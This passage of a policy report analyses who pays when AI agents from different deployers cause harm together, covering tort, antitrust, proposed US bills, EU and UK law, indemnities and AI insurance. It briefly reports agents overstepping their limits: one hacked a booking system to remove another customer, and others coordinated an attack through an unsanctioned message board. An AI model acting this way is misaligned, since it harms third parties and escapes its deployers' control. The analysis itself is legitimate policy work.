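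The rule on purely financial loss is harder to overcome. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. It held that the company had no duty to protect strangers from financial losses that did not involve injury or property damage, partly because such liability would have no clear limit. Most American states have a similar rule, with exceptions for some close relationships. Someone who loses business because an overloaded ordering system fails has much the same claim as those businesses, and will probably lose for the same reason.

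### Agents that cannot commit a tort

Even a careful employer is liable for an employee's wrongs at work, but only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this condition makes the rule hard to apply to AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person and has no legal duties to breach.

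Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If a human assistant had done this at work, that customer could argue that the employer was liable for the assistant's wrongdoing. With an AI agent, the customer has to show that the user was personally at fault, perhaps for giving the agent too much freedom.

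The test in Weil's Rhode Island bill is whether the same conduct by a human would be a legal wrong. That test would help the person who lost a place in the class, but it would not help in the overload case, because ten human buyers who each placed a reasonable number of orders would not have committed a tort.

Agency law sometimes applies between companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the software company, which, unlike its software, can commit a legal wrong.

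Courts have tended to reject deployers' attempts to blame the AI itself. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline then refused to pay it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The passenger's case was easier than most cases of harm that emerges between agents, because he knew which company had misled him.

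California has put the same principle into a statute. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new basis for liability, and defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

Anita Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defense. The wording seems broad enough to deny it to all three. A more serious limitation is that each company can still argue that another company's agent caused the loss, and in the chain case each may be partly right.

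### The three cases in an American court

Buyers in the pricing case would sue under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements to restrict competition. Sellers who watch one another and keep their prices high without agreeing to do so do not break that law, so they owe nothing even if they overcharge buyers by $1 million. But if the buyers can prove an agreement, they can recover three times their loss and may collect the whole $3 million from any one seller, who has no right under federal law to make the others contribute.

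Companies that use the same software have not necessarily made an agreement. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licenses did not restrict how the hotels competed. A California law that took effect in 2026, AB 325, makes it illegal to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting its prices. It also lets buyers bring a case with less initial evidence of a conspiracy. Sellers whose agents run on the same model might be using a shared algorithm under the law if the agents draw on competitors' data. But buyers would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, and agents can learn to match each other's prices without either.

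In the overload case, the rule on purely financial loss applies to outsiders who lost business. It would not apply if the outage injured someone, for example by delaying a hospital's delivery of medicine. The victim could then sue any deployer that had been careless.

The company that runs the overloaded service has better options. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a price-comparison site to stop sending its software to eBay about 100,000 times a day. The visits made up at most about 1.5% of the requests eBay received, but the court reasoned that if it allowed them, other sites would do the same and together they might overwhelm eBay's system. This is unusually close to a ruling on emergent harm, but it was a preliminary order to stop, not an award of damages. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a claim like eBay's requires actual damage to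 a computer system or interference with how it works. The claim also belongs to the company that runs the service, so it does not compensate the service's customers.

The chain case is the most promising for victims because the customer usually has a contract with at least one of the companies. A company that breaks a contract normally owes damages whether or not it was careless. Almost every American state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Suppose a customer's goods arrive late because two companies' agents interpreted the word "deadline" differently. The customer can claim against the seller for late delivery without finding out whose agent was wrong. The seller then has to try to recover the money from the other company.

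| Case | Who loses | Best claim against a deployer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Buyers | Antitrust claim against the sellers | Fails without proof of an agreement |
| Overload | Outsiders who lose business | Negligence claim against careless deployers | Usually fails if the loss is purely financial |
| Chain | A customer of one of the companies | Contract claim against that company | Often succeeds, unless the contract limits liability |

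### Lawsuits instead of rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the White House's preference for lawsuits over new rules, telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate," Stanciuc reports. At the end of September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

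The debate followed several incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into outside systems, notably the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), more than 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in connection with that attack, and about 700 carried it out.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and that few precedents establish who must pay for what a rogue agent does or how careful companies must be. California is testing the question for developers in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards (*Law at the Speed of AI*). When harm emerges between different deployers' agents, existing law mostly leaves the loss with the victims.

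### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Some courts are starting to treat AI as a product without a new statute. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer.

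The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff challenging the design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A deployer would be liable in the same way only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Using the system as its developer intended would count as neither. In the counterfeit example, the manufacturer that let its agents report shops without any checks would owe nothing under the Act if the developer intended that use. Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 1,000 would not make a deployer liable either. State negligence law would still apply unless it conflicted with the Act.

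As an exception, a deployer can be liable for whatever the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong itself. Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, summarize this as the deployer standing in for the developer. The exception gives deployers a reason to buy from developers that can pay damages.

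The bill's most useful feature for victims of emergent harm is that it counts financial injury as harm. A buyer who overpaid could argue that a pricing agent should have been designed differently, without proving that the sellers had agreed on anything. The bill's definition of design also covers unexpected behaviors that appear in a product. But the buyer would still have to trace the loss to a defect in one developer's product, which would be difficult if the prices resulted from several products reacting to one another.

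Under the provision on shared fault, a developer and a deployer who both contributed to a harm may each be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." That contradicts the usual meaning of joint and several liability, so a court would have to decide which part of the provision to follow. National Law Review raises a separate concern about fairness, since the Act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law.

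Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to create civil and criminal liability for both developers of agents and their operators, which this reference calls deployers. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

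The standard for deployers is therefore the more lenient one. The man who wanted a place in the fitness class would probably escape liability, because he seems not to have known how the agent would get it. Before the plan was announced, Roll Call described a standard of reckless deployment, which might cover a user who ignored an obvious risk. Under either standard, the bill covers only hacking, so it excludes agents that log in with permission and send too many orders, and agents that set high prices.

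Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7 (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Because the draft targets developers, it would affect deployers mainly through the prices and terms developers offer them.

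Two other drafts would impose a duty of care, which is closer to ordinary negligence. The Trump America AI Act would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, the overridden laws could include AB 316, so victims in California might lose that law's protection while gaining the federal duty of care.

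At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm proposed holding developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers for cyberattacks by agents.

None of these proposals has become law. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but LaCasse reported a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Either way, any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Durbin did not seek re-election, so he will not be in the next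 Congress to reintroduce a bill.

The next Congress may be more receptive to AI legislation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills in September. Democrats then won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

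### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published two bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt, and the bills treat deployers in opposite ways.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The act would exempt deployers unless one of those developers controls them, but deployers would remain liable under other laws.

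Harm from separate accidents can add up to these thresholds. Deaths and injuries are totaled over twelve months for each developer's models, and property damage is totaled over the same period. If thousands of companies ran agents on the same model and the agents together caused 100 deaths, the developer could be liable even though no single deployer had caused a catastrophe. The bill is therefore better suited to emergent harm than its title suggests, but it does not count overpayments or lost business, and it does not add together deaths and injuries from different developers' models.

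The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, if their conduct was a sufficiently direct cause. Courts would divide the loss according to how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, and what each knew about the risks. Of the two bills, this one demands more of deployers, but a victim would first have to prove that the model was defective.

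It also addresses the worry that liability discourages record-keeping. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The duty does not apply to deployers, who hold the logs that would show how many agents each company ran and what those agents were allowed to do.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Harms | Reach to cross-deployer harm |
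|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system, or whose developer is out of reach | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability for defects | Injury, property, financial and emotional harm | Only if a victim can trace it to a defective product |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Knowledge for operators; failure to install reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | Hacking only |
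| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm caused by agents | Unclear |
| Trump America AI Act draft | Developers and deployers | Duty of care | Foreseeable harm | Possible, if a deployer was careless |
| Catastrophic harm model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Strict | Catastrophes | Yes, if the harm is large enough |
| Product liability model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Product defect | Harm covered by state product law | Only through a defective model |

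### Europe and Britain

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be strictly liable if a defective agent injures someone. A deployer is not liable under the directive for merely using an agent, but it becomes liable if it builds the agent itself, sells it under its own name or substantially modifies it.

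The directive comes closer than most American law to recognizing harm between agents. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. If a home-heating agent reacts badly to signals from an electricity company's agent, and a frozen pipe floods the house, the owner could argue that the heating agent was defective because its developer should have expected such signals.

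The directive will nevertheless do little in the three cases. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used solely for work, and data used for work even if they are also used privately. It does not cover overpayments or lost business. Claims against deployers for those losses depend on national law. German courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. French courts do not exclude such losses as a category, so a victim in the overload case might do better in France. The victim would still have to prove fault and a direct causal link. EU competition law, like American law, does not prohibit parallel pricing unless the sellers coordinate in some way.

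A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue deployers, but the European Commission withdrew its 2022 proposal in 2025. If a victim had shown that a developer or user of AI was at fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These powers would have helped victims when records were missing or an AI system was hard to explain, but less when no deployer had been at fault.

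English law is also reluctant to compensate financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a metal factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on work it could not do while the power was off. Customers of an overloaded service would usually suffer the second kind of loss.

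The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a draft legal statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026. The taskforce's statements are not binding, but courts often take them seriously. In the taskforce's view, AI has no legal personality under English law, so people and companies must bear responsibility for what it does. An employer cannot be liable for an AI system as it would be for an employee, but it can be liable for its own negligence or for an employee's careless use of AI. The taskforce leaves open how contract and negligence law apply together when several agents interact. British product law also remains narrower than the new EU directive, because it is doubtful whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied separately from physical goods.

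### How contracts move the loss

A contract between a developer and a deployer can determine who finally pays for harm to a stranger, but it cannot take away the stranger's right to sue. A liability cap limits what one party owes the other, often to the fees for the past year. An indemnity requires one party to reimburse the other for damages the other must pay to someone else.

Suppose the manufacturer's agents wrongly close ten honest shops, at a cost of $100,000 each, and a court finds the manufacturer and the developer equally responsible. Each owes the shops $500,000. If the manufacturer has agreed to indemnify the developer, it must also repay the developer's half and bears the full $1 million. If the developer has agreed to indemnify the manufacturer but capped the indemnity at $50,000 in fees, the manufacturer recovers $50,000 of its own half and bears the other $450,000.

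The Future of Life Institute argues that developers routinely use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. The complaint is fair when a small deployer does not understand the risk, but weaker when a large one does, because the developer can then charge more for a safer agent and the deployer controls how many agents to run. An indemnity also covers only what the company giving it can pay. If the manufacturer had only $200,000, the developer would still bear most of its own share.

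The proposed AI LEAD Act would stop a developer from enforcing a contract clause that unreasonably limits its liability to a deployer. The model bills would void any promise by a deployer to pay damages the developer owes under those bills. In the shop example, the first rule could remove the $50,000 cap, and the second could free the manufacturer from paying the developer's $500,000. The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but generally lets them divide the cost among themselves. Under English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other limits on liability must be reasonable.

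These rules concern companies along one supply chain, but cross-deployer harm involves companies that may have no contract with one another. In the overload case, however, every deployer has a contract with the service. In the ten-deployer example, the service could write a fee of $5,000 a year for unrestrained agents into its terms. Restraint costs $4,000, so all ten deployers would choose it. This requires no new law, but the service needs logs that show which agents are unrestrained. It also has little reason to charge the fee if outsiders bear the losses and it loses no customers. Sellers in the pricing case cannot use this solution, because a contract between rivals about how their agents set prices could itself be an illegal agreement.

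## Can insurance make deployers safer?

A company that owes damages, whether under a court order or its own contract, can pay only what it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that a company too poor to pay for the harm it may cause takes too little care and does too much risky activity, because any loss beyond its assets falls on someone else. It also has little reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

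### Deployers that cannot pay

The ambient charge is especially sensitive to this problem because every deployer must pay for the whole group's harm. In the ten-deployer example, restraint costs a deployer $4,000 a year and lowers its charge by $10,000, so all ten restrain their agents. But if the state can collect only $3,000 a year from each deployer, restraint saves a deployer at most $3,000, which is less than it costs, so none of them restrain their agents.

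Suppose instead that the state can collect 50 from each deployer, and that deployers pay for restraint out of income their owners would otherwise have taken. If the other nine restrain their agents, the tenth would owe 10 without restraint and could pay it, so it prefers to spend the 4 on restraint. If none of the other nine does, the tenth owes 90 with restraint and 100 without. It loses its 50 either way, so it saves the 4. Two outcomes are therefore stable: all ten restrain their agents, or none does.

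The bad outcome disappears only if each deployer has more than 94 in assets, even though its own agent causes just 10 in harm. Under the fault-based rule, no deployer ever owes more than 10, and assets above 4 are enough to make restraint worthwhile.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a complication. If the 4 came out of the same 50, restraint would cost nothing to a deployer that was going to lose the 50 to the state anyway. This effect matters less when an accident is unlikely.

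Large companies can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if a disaster would exhaust a developer's assets and insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

Companies seem to respond to these incentives. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared American industries by how many dangerous substances they exposed workers to. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small companies by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. They could not observe motives, and small companies may have multiplied for other reasons. But the pattern fits what Alberini and Austin suspected, that risky work shifted toward small firms after states adopted strict liability for toxic waste.

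*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides a cleaner test. It studies a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection then released 5% to 9% more toxic emissions, apparently because they spent less on pollution control rather than because they produced more. A deployer could get similar protection by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

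### How cover changes behavior

Liability insurance replaces an uncertain and possibly ruinous bill with a regular premium. An insurer can make clients more careful by charging careful clients less, leaving each client to pay the first part of any loss (a deductible), auditing them, or refusing cover to those that lack certain precautions. If the insurer does none of these things, insurance creates moral hazard, because the client no longer pays for its own carelessness.

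In the counterfeit example, checking a sample of an agent's reports costs the manufacturer $3,000 and lowers the chance of a wrongful $100,000 loss to a shop from 10% to 4%. If the manufacturer has full cover and its premium doesn't depend on the checks, it will not make them. A deductible would make the checks worthwhile only if it exceeded $50,000, which would leave less than half of the loss insured. An insurer that can verify the checks can do better by charging $4,000 with checks and $10,000 without, because the manufacturer will then spend $3,000 on checks to save $6,000 on its premium.

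Now suppose the manufacturer can pay only 30% of any loss. Without insurance or checks, it expects to pay 3 in damages per agent. Full cover and checks would cost it 7, so it won't buy cover unless the law requires it. The table shows what different kinds of compulsory cover would do, ignoring insurers' running costs. As before, successive agents bring in 20, 12, 8, 5 and 2.

| Arrangement | Care | Agents | Net benefit to society |
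|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | 4 | 5 |
| Premium based on the company's size | None | 5 | −3 |
| Premium of 10 for each agent | None | 2 | 12 |
| Premium of 4 with verified checks, 10 without | Check a sample | 3 | 19 |

A premium based on the company's size is worse than no insurance, because an extra agent costs the manufacturer nothing. A fixed premium for each agent does much better because the manufacturer, though still careless, runs only the agents that are worth their full cost. Only the last arrangement does as well as strict liability for a company that can pay.

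### Do insurers reduce harm in practice?

Trout proposes a two-step test for when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. The first step is to identify what keeps companies from taking enough care without insurance. Apart from a lack of assets, the reasons may include a rush to win customers, hope of a government bailout, and overconfident founders. If none of these applies, insurers have little to correct. The second step is to ask whether insurers have the means and motive to correct the problem. He finds that they try hardest when a few large clients face catastrophic losses. Insurers that specialize in one industry do better than general ones, as do mutuals, which are owned by the companies they cover.

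Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, though he says the company did not fund the research. His conclusions only partly favor the industry. He thinks insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt strangers, and little with small, frequent accidents that hurt customers.

There is plenty for insurance to correct among deployers, because their victims are often strangers and the deployers may have few assets. But there are a great many deployers, most would buy small policies, and an insurer cannot afford to inspect each one closely.

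The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, one of their arguments is that competition weakens an insurer's reason to make its clients safer. If an insurer pays to improve a client's safety, a rival can offer the safer client a lower premium and take the business. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be effective.

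Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the most relevant precedent for AI. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to improve security. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers assessed clients with questionnaires that missed technical details, and avoided more thorough inspections for fear of losing business. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so companies had little reason to invest in security. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept the findings of an investigation off the record, which reduced the client's liability if a victim sued but did not reduce the harm.

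Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI agents, and say insurers will struggle to model risks such as agents placing unwanted orders. Trout replies that premiums based on the scale of a company's operations can still correct how much it does, even if they don't make it more careful. The table supports this, but only if the premium rises with the number of agents or their activity. Revenue is a poor substitute, because a small company can run thousands of agents.

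Trout adds that insurers can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, where users must give a second proof of identity. This is harder with AI because experts agree less about which precautions work.

Money without inspection may not even help customers to choose a careful company. Bauer (2026), who works at a compliance firm, models this in *Insuring the Fallback*. Professional firms in the model use AI, and some have kept staff who can catch its mistakes. A firm can show that it has such staff by promising to pay for errors, since a firm without them would expect to pay more often. The range of jobs for which one such promise can separate the two kinds of firm is proportional to

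*W + (1 + λ) · q · K*

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *q* is the probability that an audit reveals what kind of firm it is, and *λ* is the insurer's markup. If *q* is zero, the insurer's capital adds nothing, however large it is. With no markup, $2 million of the firm's own capital and $10 million of the insurer's, the sum is $2 million without audits and $7 million if audits succeed half the time.

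### Bonds, fuel tanks and reactors

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who found strong evidence of moral hazard in American car insurance, and a more recent study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. For pollution, he finds that cover for frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for rare and severe leaks has tended to reduce them.

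In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring nearly all oil and gas operators, rather than only some, to post bonds or other financial security. Under a bond, a third party promises to pay if the operator fails to meet its obligations, such as plugging old wells. Before this, an operator could go bankrupt and leave the state responsible for its wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that the requirement drove out many small operators with poor environmental records, and that larger companies with better records took over most of their production. It also found that environmental outcomes among small operators improved.

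This is good evidence that requiring companies to guarantee payment reduces harm. It is weaker evidence for insurance, because a bond creates less moral hazard. A bond's issuer can demand its money back from the operator, while a liability insurer normally bears the loss itself.

Underground fuel tanks allow a more direct test of insurers' pricing. Many states ran public funds that paid to clean up leaks and charged all tank owners similar rates. Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, so owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old and leak-prone tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, largely because owners closed or replaced risky tanks.

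The study compared insurance with a public fund that ignored risk, so it shows that premiums should depend on risk, as in the counterfeit example, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. A tank's age and type are also easy to check, whereas an agent's behavior may change whenever its developer updates the model.

Nuclear power is the best-known case of compulsory catastrophe insurance. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, concentrated liability on them and limited how much they could owe. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Today each operator buys its own cover, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that cover, all operators contribute. The federal government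 backs both layers.

The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. Trout reports that the pool's ratings agree fairly well with the government safety regulator's. He also cites a 1981 analysis of premiums, which implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later experience came closer to the insurers' figure. Some of the difference may reflect caution, since insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand.

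It is hard to tell how much safety the insurance added, because the government also licensed and inspected every reactor. The limit on liability weakens operators' incentive to prevent harm, since they do not pay for harm above it. The shared layer also gives each operator only a weak financial incentive. If about a hundred reactors split a loss equally, each bears about 1% of it. But the shared layer does give operators a reason to watch one another.

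### The AI insurance market in 2026

American insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies faster than specialists are replacing the cover. A general liability policy protects a business that injures someone or damages their property. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from these policies, as Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August and found no product from the regulated market to replace the excluded cover.

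According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, more than 60 groups of insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of insurers' requests. The broadest wording, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. The organization that writes insurers' standard clauses confirmed in July that it was drafting new ones for AI agents.

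Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may choose not to, and one of them, AIG, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. The insurance industry is also divided. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new clauses to cause coverage disputes.

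Many other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputed claims. According to CSIS, a July 2026 study by AIUC and others found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI and whose premiums did not account for it. Such cover is also bad for safety, because a deployer whose insurer hasn't thought about agents can add a thousand of them without paying a higher premium, as in the worst row of the table.

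The exclusions may matter less in the pricing and overload cases than they seem to, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and the losses in these cases are mostly financial. A deployer would need a different policy for those losses, such as one covering professional or technology errors.

Specialist insurers offer cover for AI, but in modest amounts. According to CSIS, Armilla offers up to $25 million for each client and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a particular AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Insurers increasingly question clients about their AI or set conditions for cover. Beazley asks how a client governs its AI, and AIUC requires clients to meet AIUC-1, its own standard for agents.

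A typical deployer uses another company's model, which makes the deployer harder to insure. An AXA XL policy extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Insurers can more easily assess a client that controls its model and can show how it works.

Abraham and Sharkey expect worries about whether insurers can cover AI to prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS objects that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. It recommends shared records of AI incidents and licensed organizations to verify AI systems. The idea of licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report. Recent growth in AI insurance supports Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that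 cover will be available, but experience with cyber insurance suggests that a market can grow without making its clients safer.

### Why emergent harm is hard to insure

The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), written for a California policy group, warn that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the cost of harm unless they are liable for it. By that reasoning, insurance would do little to change most sellers in the pricing case, because they owe nothing for the harm. Trout accepts that regulation by insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms" and with harms that lack a clear chain of causes.

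Even if the law made deployers liable, their losses would tend to occur at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the total will exceed $20 million less than once a century. If all the deployers use the same model and one flaw in it causes every loss, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

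Shared models make correlated claims likely. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expected many companies to get their agents from a handful of developers, so that one model's failure could affect many uses at once. Claims for emergent harm would be correlated even if every deployer used a different model, because one outage caused by interacting agents could produce a claim against every deployer whose agents were involved.

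Insurers also have almost no record of such losses to learn from. They sometimes offer cover anyway, as they did for nuclear plants when they had little experience of accidents. Trout finds that insurers have priced risks fairly well when they knew what to worry about, and badly when they didn't. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, they generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Experiments have now shown that agents can overload a shared budget or keep prices high, so these risks are no longer unknown, but it is still unclear how much they are likely to cost in real markets.

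The most distinctive difficulty is that a deployer's risk depends on other deployers' agents. An insurer can inspect its client's tanks or reactor, but it may have no right to inspect the other agents that its client's agents deal with. If an insurer had tested Lee's DeepSeek sellers only against copies of themselves, it would have charged too little to cover them in a market with Gemini sellers. The right premium might also change overnight if a rival switched models.

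Splitting deployers among competing insurers can also make the discount for restraint too small. In the ten-deployer example, suppose the law divides the loss equally and each deployer has a different insurer. If one deployer restrains its agent, the total loss falls by 10, but its insurer pays only 1 less. The insurer will therefore offer a discount of no more than 1 for restraint that costs 4. An insurer that covers five of the ten saves 5 for each agent restrained and can afford a large enough discount, while one that covers all ten saves the full 10.

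This is a reason, apart from the cost of inspections, to think a concentrated insurance market would handle emergent harm better. Trout makes a similar point about fire prevention, which also protects neighboring buildings that a rival insurer may cover. The insurer must still be able to tell which deployers have restrained their agents.

### Compulsory cover and a mutual insurer

Compulsory insurance would deal directly with judgment-proof deployers. Almost every American state already requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Weil and colleagues, some of whom work for an insurer, recommend a similar requirement for certain uses of AI. If each of the ten deployers had to carry cover of 100, the ambient charge would work again whatever their assets. Each insurer would owe the whole charge, so it would save 10 if its client restrained its agent. It could therefore offer the client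 a discount of more than 4 for doing so, even if it insured no other deployer.

The drawback is that insurers would have to be ready to pay every deployer's charge at once. With thousands of deployers, the charges would total thousands of times the harm. Insurers might refuse to provide cover, or charge so much that deployers withdrew useful agents. A fault-based rule would require far less cover.

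Trout argues against broadly requiring developers and deployers to carry around $100 million of insurance each. He expects insurers to compete for this business with little inspection and learn the risk only as claims come in, and the largest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require only a few leading developers to carry $2 billion or more, for catastrophes only, from an insurer they don't individually own. That might help if a flaw in one model caused a disaster across many deployers, but it wouldn't address an overloaded ordering system or limit how many agents deployers run.

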